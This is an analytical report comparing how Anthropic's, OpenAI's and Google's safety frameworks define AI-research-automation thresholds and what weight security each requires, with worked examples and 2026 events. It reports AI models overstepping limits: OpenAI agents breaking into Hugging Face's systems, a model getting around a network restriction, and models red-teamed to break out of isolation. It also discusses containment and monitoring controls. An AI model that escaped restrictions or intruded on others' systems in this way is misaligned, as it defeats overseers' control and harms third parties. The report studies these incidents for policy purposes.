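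The other way is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve twice as fast as a baseline. The new pace must be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity, so that if the trend continued it would probably speed up further.

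Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, the baseline is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, which together give a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of progress at the usual rate (3³). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement to double the overall pace. If the company instead bought enough chips to increase its computing power 27-fold, and algorithms improved at their usual rate, the total would also be 81. But the second condition would fail, because automation would not have caused the doubling.

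For the same reason, Anthropic warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run, and may find that the next improvement is harder than the last.

The 81-fold figure also isn't directly comparable with the 1,000-fold figure from 2025, because the ninefold baseline is only an illustration and leaves out the gains after training that Anthropic included in its 35-fold estimate. Both thresholds require two years of progress in one. The main differences are that the old threshold had a fixed baseline, 2018 to 2024, and applied regardless of what caused the acceleration.

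Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold precisely. In version 3.0 it was the point at which a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The July version specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stays constant or falls. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI then speeds it up further. Anthropic sees a strong case for expecting a steady trend if other factors keep slowing progress by as much as AI speeds it up.

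That makes sense for spotting a runaway process, but less sense for weight security. Suppose that without AI tools, the yearly scale-up would have fallen from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, because chips were scarce and the easy discoveries had all been made. AI tools bring it back up to 9. Since 9 is 3², the tools have doubled the pace of progress, but there has been no "dramatic acceleration" because the overall rate is no higher than before. A thief who stole the model would still get whatever it adds to research, and might have plenty of chips. In this case, the model could meet the threshold only if it could replace the researchers outright.

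Anthropic also no longer has a lower research threshold. It removed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, in version 3.0, two weeks after concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach it. When it announced that conclusion, Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It now says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but version 3.4 has none.

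### What happens when a model crosses the threshold

Crossing the threshold no longer triggers a new security standard, but it does make a model "highly capable" in Anthropic's terminology, which has procedural effects. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must describe its security measures and how well they work. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it thinks it meets the industry-wide standard. If Anthropic had a model that automated research but lacked roughly SL4 security, it should therefore have to admit the gap, although it can redact details that would help an attacker.

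Anthropic must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and publish their comments, which may include disagreement with the redactions, but they cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in some situations that depend on its competitors' position.

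### Why Anthropic separated the columns

The main reason the policy gives is a collective action problem: the risk to society depends on all developers, so a company that stopped alone to improve its safeguards might let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic had already allowed for a version of this argument in the 2025 exception for competitors. Dependence on other companies used to be a footnote, but since version 3.0 it has shaped the whole policy.

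In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained how its experience with earlier versions had led to the change. It considered ASL-3 a success because the requirement had pushed it to build stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost. It was much less optimistic about the higher levels because of three problems that it thought made each other worse.

The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would be a clear signal, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it often could neither rule out a dangerous capability nor demonstrate one. It took precautions in such cases, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

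Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had expected to need their help with the most demanding safeguards, but found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements. Its example was weight security, for which it cited RAND's 2024 conclusion about SL5. But Anthropic's industry column asks for SL4, about which RAND reached no such conclusion, so the example doesn't show that a single company could not reach the level Anthropic now recommends. The example is more relevant to the old rule, under which Anthropic expected that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4.

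Anthropic chose to change the rules openly before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 loosely enough to be sure of meeting it, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also favors honesty about constraints over retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain.

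### The security goals and their dates

Anthropic's more specific plans are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken goals just because it failed to meet them. The table shows the goals most relevant to protecting weights, as of the 19 October 2026 update.

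| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a mock secure research environment: list the components needed and make a first estimate of costs and time | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Broadly achieved in substance, by Anthropic's own assessment |
| Prototype of "provable inference", which checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's own assessment |
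| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of key security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress |

The top two goals were the moonshots. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidate projects that the company published in February. They included a study of whether confidential computing could protect models throughout research and development, and a trial in which staff would work with models only through software interfaces, without direct access to the raw weights. Both correspond to measures in RAND's benchmarks. Anthropic chose one of the seven, the mock research environment, and added a new project, provable inference.

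The mock environment simulates on a small scale how Anthropic would do research under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical protection. Its main purpose is to find out how much productivity the company would lose. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to put the people and resources into "leveling up", which it thought would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

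By October Anthropic was somewhat more positive. It reported that it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the cost, and begun adding some of the controls it had identified to its real systems. It had not concentrated on physical protection. It plans to move inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future". It gave no such plan for research and training, which are harder to isolate.

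An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might alter or replace a model instead of copying it, for example to sabotage the company's work. Provable inference would help reveal this by checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on its live systems. While building it, the company began signing all text passed between its models and its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Provable inference would do little to stop someone from copying the weights and running them elsewhere.

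"Leveling up" is therefore the most important goal for preventing theft in the near term. Anthropic describes it as a major hardening of its internal systems, based on the idea that security is only as good as its weakest point. In October, Anthropic expanded the goal to include the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it is building more data centres of its own. It aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements, so it could meet the goal with some weaknesses left open.

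The target date for "Leveling up", 1 July 2027, may also be late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its Roadmap goals by then and names several, including the moonshots and the central records, but not "Leveling up".

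## OpenAI: one security standard at High and a halt at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one security standard for every model that reaches High, the lower of its two danger thresholds. If a model reaches Critical, the upper threshold, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified what protection such a model needs. The framework doesn't use RAND's scale. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the latest, although OpenAI has been working on a successor since August 2026.

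The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", OpenAI's term for speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In version 2, OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category called model autonomy because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and its consequences hard to predict.

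### The two self-improvement thresholds

| Threshold | What the model does | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024 | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| Critical | Fully automates AI research. Either it is a superhuman research scientist, or it has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

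High depends on how much help researchers get from a model. As Anthropic warns about its own threshold, making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, so a company might pass High well before its models started improving noticeably faster. The fixed 2024 baseline is useful because, without it, researchers who already relied on AI tools might see each new model as only a small step.

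At Critical, OpenAI calls the superhuman researcher a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging one. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. A Critical model might make an equivalent step in four weeks, which implies that the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a new generation arrived every four weeks for three months, OpenAI would have about three of them before it could confirm the lagging indicator. The leading indicator is supposed to reveal the change earlier, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" or name a test for it.

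OpenAI doesn't mention theft in its reasons for these thresholds. It says that by High it should already have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical. At Critical, it worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight could identify them, and that people could lose control of the system. OpenAI says elsewhere that its approach to Critical models must hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as against the models themselves. But it makes no argument about what someone could do with the stolen weights of a model that can automate research, so it's hard to work out from the framework how strong the security should be.

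### What the High standard contains

The High standard is in an appendix, C.3, which lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models. In general terms, they are:

- threat models that cover outside and inside adversaries, with regular reviews
- several overlapping barriers, such as guarded data centres, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption
- access only for people whose jobs need it, with multifactor login, company-managed devices and logs
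- code reviews, checks on suppliers, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
- round-the-clock monitoring, prompt repair of known flaws, and test attacks
- regular audits by outside firms, with public summaries of the results.

In the appendix, OpenAI says its practices align with established frameworks, including ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), SOC 2 (a type of audit report on a company's controls) and NIST SP 800-53 (the US government's catalogue of security controls). Banks and cloud companies also use these general standards. The appendix doesn't name an attacker class or a RAND level, and a good audit report would show that OpenAI follows the standards, but not which attackers it could withstand.

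In RAND's terms, C.3 is a benchmark without a goal, and it is fairly loose. OpenAI says access must be "strictly limited" but doesn't say to how many people, and it says only that access to a model "may" need additional approvals. The word "weights" doesn't appear in C.3. Many of the practices resemble RAND's SL2 measures and a few resemble SL3, but the list has no equivalent of SL3's central storage for weights or its interfaces that make copying hard. A company could probably satisfy C.3 with security close to SL2.

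The same security standard applies to all three categories, but the other safeguards differ. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI also requires protection against misuse before external release. For a model at High in cybersecurity, it requires that same protection and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against the model acting on its own. For a model at High in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only the security standard.

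The lack of misuse safeguards makes some sense, because improving AI systems is legitimate work and there is no obvious class of requests to refuse. It's harder to see why OpenAI leaves out safeguards against a misaligned model, given its worry about losing control. The framework's section on less mature risks partly fills this gap. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards, for any model at High or Critical, as a possible response to models that can act for a long time without direction.

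Using one standard also means that the High self-improvement threshold may add no security requirements in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If a model already treated as High in cybersecurity later reached High in self-improvement, the framework would require no additional protection for its weights.

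### More detail on weights, but still no attacker

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It supplements the older Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

In the security section of the newer framework, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multi-person approval and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to the weights, at a limited rate. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, looks for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

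This is closer to RAND's SL3 than C.3 is, particularly on insiders and interfaces. The list doesn't mention protecting weights while a program is using them, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures, though OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI again doesn't say which attackers the measures should stop.

The governance framework also has one set of security measures for all frontier models, although it sorts models into three tiers each for cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, which includes self-improvement. In the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. The framework has no automatic halt either, because OpenAI can approve a model for continued development and internal use if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The security section therefore gives a better idea of OpenAI's ordinary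 protections, but it doesn't supply the missing standard for Critical.

### The case for one standard and a halt

There are good reasons to have a single security standard. A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities the developer didn't consider when it set up the protection. If the same model is good at biology, hacking and AI research, separate standards for each ability would all apply to the same files, and the developer would have to meet the strictest one. With one standard, OpenAI can build the controls once, hire outside firms to audit them repeatedly, and have them in place before later models need them.

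The halt at Critical is also a reasonable response to uncertainty about how to secure a Critical model. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about what SL4 and SL5 should contain. OpenAI could have chosen a security level anyway. Because it made a halt the default instead, OpenAI bears the burden of its own uncertainty and can't train a Critical model further until it knows how to protect that model. This should encourage the company to work on the problem early.

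Like Google's security condition, the halt applies during development as well as at release. OpenAI's first draft in 2023 already had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which thezvi liked in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

To end the halt, OpenAI must specify controls "that would meet a Critical standard", but the framework doesn't contain that standard. It doesn't identify the attackers that the controls should stop or promise to show the controls to outsiders. On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the controls, even if it hasn't installed them. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

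People with a strong interest in ending the halt would make the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its participation. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so after a halt, OpenAI's leaders could approve the standard that let the company's most important project restart. Under some conditions, they could also lower the required safeguards if a competitor had a comparable model with weaker ones.

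OpenAI knew in 2025 that this part of the framework was unfinished, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Its announcement of version 2, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, likewise called the framework a "living document".

### Astra and the first use of the Critical rule

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The category was cybersecurity, but the framework applies the same rule to self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

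On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It said it was introducing stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and pausing internal Astra work that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. The quoted phrase is the most specific statement about weight protection in OpenAI's three main posts on the episode. OpenAI didn't explain what it had enhanced or which attackers it had in mind.

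Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail about the company's research systems. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It had divided its networks so that a single break-in wouldn't open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It had also reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and was investing in automated attacks on its own defences. The strictest version of these rules applied to Astra and all cyber-related work.

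OpenAI introduced many of these changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The changes are mainly meant to prevent a model from escaping, but they should also help somewhat against theft, because an intruder who wants to copy weights needs a way out of the network too. They would do less against an employee who is allowed to handle the weights, or against a state that had tampered with the hardware before OpenAI bought it.

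OpenAI stopped only part of its development. After the July break-in, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards). Astra work that already met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

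Whether this followed the framework is arguable. Until 1 September OpenAI treated Critical only as a possibility, and by then it had controls it considered sufficient, so it could say it had met the condition before the halt formally applied. But the three posts contain no general Critical standard that an outsider could compare those controls with. OpenAI also hadn't published the update it had expected to make before it had a Critical model.

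*Path to Astra* doesn't name a standard for weight security. It describes two ways in which Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. The protections against malicious people all depend on OpenAI running the model. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse, and gives only selected testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. These protections wouldn't stop someone with a stolen copy for long. OpenAI left further details of its security testing to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

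The large training run restarted three weeks after the first announcement, which suggests that weight security changed little in that time. RAND's guide to SL3 allows six to 12 months to phase in that level. Either Astra's weights already had strong protection, or OpenAI didn't think that Critical in cybersecurity called for a major improvement.

A model that reached Critical in self-improvement would be a harder case than Astra, which OpenAI could release while withholding its most dangerous functions from most customers. If a model can automate AI research, the use that worries OpenAI most is also the one its own researchers would want most. A halt would deprive them of it, so OpenAI would be under more pressure to settle quickly on a Critical standard. Astra provides some evidence that OpenAI will accept real delays and expense. OpenAI introduced new monitoring for Astra even though it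 estimated that the monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

### What the rewrite has produced

In the 18 August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) called this a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that another version was in preparation. It isn't clear how much of the original preparedness team is working on it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

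OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI as testing models under the framework. OpenAI has instead published a series of posts about new practices, most of which concern controlling models during training.

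OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. The company also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. If it adopts such a rule, it would have to produce the evidence before each major run, whether or not anyone had judged the model Critical. This could make the halt less dependent on a single difficult judgement, but OpenAI would still need to decide what the documentation should prove about weight security.

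OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), organises protection around the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction on 20 September. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

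Stricter isolation during training should make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out, but the isolation loosens once the model is deployed internally. According to IT之家, employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour. A model that speeds up OpenAI's research would do much of its useful work at this stage.

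Outside assessment of OpenAI's models has also expanded. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the models from inside the company. Their work covers alignment, monitoring and training, and none of the tasks ITPro describes tests whether someone could steal the weights. Depending on the task, the assessors may receive source code and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so OpenAI has more people to include in its access controls.

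OpenAI is also asking for common rules. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a further proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on AI capabilities. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a limit, instead of halting afterward. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on how well a company can monitor its models, which would leave weight security to be addressed separately.

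## What the three frameworks would ask of the same model

The table compares the research automation thresholds in Google's framework (version 3.1), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) and OpenAI's framework (version 2). Each company can rewrite its policy, so "binding" here means only that the company has said it will meet the requirement.

| Threshold | Trigger | Measured against | Security named | Binding on the company? | When it applies |
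|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: acceleration | People have used the model, and AI progress has become substantially faster | "Historical rates", with no years given | SL3 | Partly: Google may judge other security adequate | Further development and deployment |
| Google: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | The team's total cost, which the model must roughly match | SL4 | Partly, as above; Google adds that the whole field must adopt it | Further development and deployment |
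| Anthropic: automated research | Models can replace all researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change | Up to five times the cost of staff, or the pace without significant help from AI | Roughly SL4 | No: Anthropic recommends it to the industry, and its own plan names no level | The recommendation specifies no stage |
| OpenAI: High | The model has the effect of a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's High standard, with no RAND level | Yes, unless a competitor's weaker safeguards lead OpenAI to lower it | From development onwards |
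| OpenAI: Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or new generations arrive in a fifth of the time for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | None yet: development halts until OpenAI specifies it | Yes, with the same exception | From development onwards |

### One model in four steps

Suppose a developer's model raises the pace of AI progress to 1.3 times what it was, then to 2 times, then to 5 times, and finally can replace whole research teams. These numbers are invented. To set aside the question of baselines for now, suppose also that progress had been steady since 2024 and that the model causes the entire speed-up.

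| Effect of the model | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the pace | Probably no threshold | No threshold, unless Anthropic expects a doubling | Possibly High: High standard |
| 2 times the pace | Probably acceleration: SL3 | Automated research: roughly SL4, for the industry | Probably High: High standard |
| 5 times the pace | Acceleration: SL3 | No change | Critical if the pace lasts several months: halt |
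| Replaces whole teams | Automation, if the cost is similar: SL4 | No change | Critical if the model is superhuman or the fivefold pace lasts: halt |

A model that makes research 1.3 times as fast may already have reached OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on how much the model helps researchers. Suppose staff work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. An assistant that doubles the speed of staff work cuts the total time by a quarter, which makes research 1.33 times as fast. A fairly modest change in overall pace can therefore accompany a very large change in how researchers work, but it doesn't prove that their work has changed that much. OpenAI's definition also includes no test for whether a model helps as much as a mid-career engineer would.

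Whether 1.3 times is "substantially" faster in Google's sense is a matter of judgement. Google's old example of twice the 2020–2024 rate suggests it isn't, but Google has dropped that example.

If a model doubled the pace of AI research, the three companies' frameworks would suggest very different levels of security for its weights. Google would probably recommend SL3. Anthropic names a higher level, roughly SL4, but doesn't commit to it. OpenAI would require its High standard, which a company could probably meet with security close to SL2.

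In the half-and-half example, faster staff work could at most double the speed of research, because the experiments would still take half the original time even if the model did all the staff work instantly. To speed research up fivefold, the model would also have to choose better experiments or make them quicker to run.

Progress at five times the usual pace can make a model Critical under OpenAI's framework, but only if it lasts "several months". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before this condition is met. At that pace, three years of progress takes a little over seven months (36 ÷ 5), so the estimate relies on a fairly long reading of "several". Three months would allow 15 months of progress. The essay also reasonably objects that OpenAI doesn't define the period or what counts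 as a new generation of models.

The gap is larger just below the threshold. A model that kept research at four times the 2024 pace for a year would produce four years of progress without meeting the condition. OpenAI would have to halt only if it judged the model to be a superhuman researcher. However, OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, which could strengthen security earlier.

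Google would still recommend SL3 at five times the pace, as long as there was at least one research team the model couldn't fully replace. If the model could fully replace every team, Google would recommend SL4, which roughly matches Anthropic's recommendation.

Cost could still lead to different results under Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. A model that costs three times as much as the staff falls within Anthropic's factor of five but is hard to call "approximately comparable", as Google requires. OpenAI has no cost condition. But if a model only equals human researchers and the company is short of chips, it might replace everyone there while speeding up progress much less than fivefold. It would then meet neither of OpenAI's two tests for Critical, even though OpenAI describes the threshold as "fully automated AI R&D".

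### Why the thresholds do not line up

The example assumed a steady pace before the model arrived, but companies also speed up by buying chips and hiring people. Suppose a company's pace was 1 in 2024, would now be 1.5 with extra chips and staff alone, and is 3 with the model's help. OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, so it would measure a threefold speedup. Anthropic compares the current pace with the one it would expect without much help from AI, so it would measure a twofold speedup. Google would measure a threefold speedup if it took 2024 as its "historical" rate, and a larger one if it included slower years.

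The difference between OpenAI's baseline and Anthropic's will widen as long as companies keep adding resources. OpenAI's wording may reduce this difference, because it requires the model to be "causing" the faster generations. But the definition gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of the new chips.

The thresholds also differ in whether the model must already have had an effect. A newly trained model can't meet Google's acceleration threshold or OpenAI's test of faster generations, but it could meet Google's automation threshold or OpenAI's definition of a superhuman researcher. Anthropic counts a doubling that it "observe[s] or expect[s]", so it can declare its threshold met before any model has produced that doubling.

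Where a threshold depends on a model's effects, the same weights could be above it at one company and below it at another, because a company with spare chips can test more of the model's ideas than one whose clusters are full. This complicates weight security, since a thief would run the model with different chips and researchers from either company.

For a more uniform measure, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, so it needs no historical baseline and doesn't depend on how many chips a company has for experiments.

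InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those techniques matter a great deal for research, so two models with the same perplexity could differ widely in how much they speed it up.

### Anthropic: threshold met, but not by a current model

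Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that an earlier amendment had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the November announcement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

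In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model while the amendment concerns Anthropic's future research. The policy's "observe or expect" wording supports this reading.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites estimates that AI R&D has sped up by at least 1.5 times, from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times, from the card for a Haiku model. The estimate rises to about 1.9 times when recent internal models are included, so an outsider who looked only at released models could miss part of the acceleration.

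METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic may have reached the threshold months before announcing it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its *Risk Report* (2026) from August and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

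Thezvi reports that METR, in the accompanying study, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In the worked example, a speedup of 1.3 times might reach only OpenAI's High threshold, while 3 times is well past Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

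METR's Ajeya Cotra read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's definition depends partly on whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

Anthropic's best-known internal figure doesn't settle the question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic's conduct that includes the figure.

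A share of work also doesn't measure the pace of research. If 26 percent of staff work took no time in the half-and-half example, research would be only about 1.15 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.87). Claude may speed up the other 74 percent too, so the real effect could be much larger. But 26 percent is still far from replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, and none of the three frameworks uses a share of tasks as a threshold.

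The November announcement didn't oblige Anthropic to reach any RAND level, but its next Risk Report should discuss whether the company meets the recommended standard of roughly SL4. Counting from August, that report is due by February 2027. It's less clear whether the announcement triggers outside review, because that rule applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement on future models.

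Anthropic has completed part of its plan for this threshold. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished its internal system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October. This system helps against misuse of a model that Anthropic runs, but not against theft. The central records of AI development were still in progress later that month.

Anthropic has warned that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can put suitable safety and security measures in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's account of the earlier amendment. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of new models.

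According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was independent of any security incidents. The company can pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, so the delay isn't evidence that the threshold triggered a requirement.

### OpenAI and Google: no new security requirement

In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The High threshold also describes an assistant who works for people, but a more senior one, and it requires an effect equal to giving every researcher such an assistant. The claim therefore suggests that OpenAI is somewhere near High, but doesn't establish that it has reached it.

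Whether the model has reached High in self-improvement makes little difference to weight security, because OpenAI's strongest models already need the High standard on cybersecurity grounds. OpenAI has designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but that doesn't make it Critical in self-improvement, which the company assesses separately.

OpenAI's public statements suggest it doesn't think it has reached that point. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". On that view, OpenAI has no superhuman researcher that would require a halt. The statement is weaker evidence about the other Critical test, because new model generations could arrive five times as fast while people still directed the research.

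Outsiders may also have had little part in OpenAI's assessments of self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

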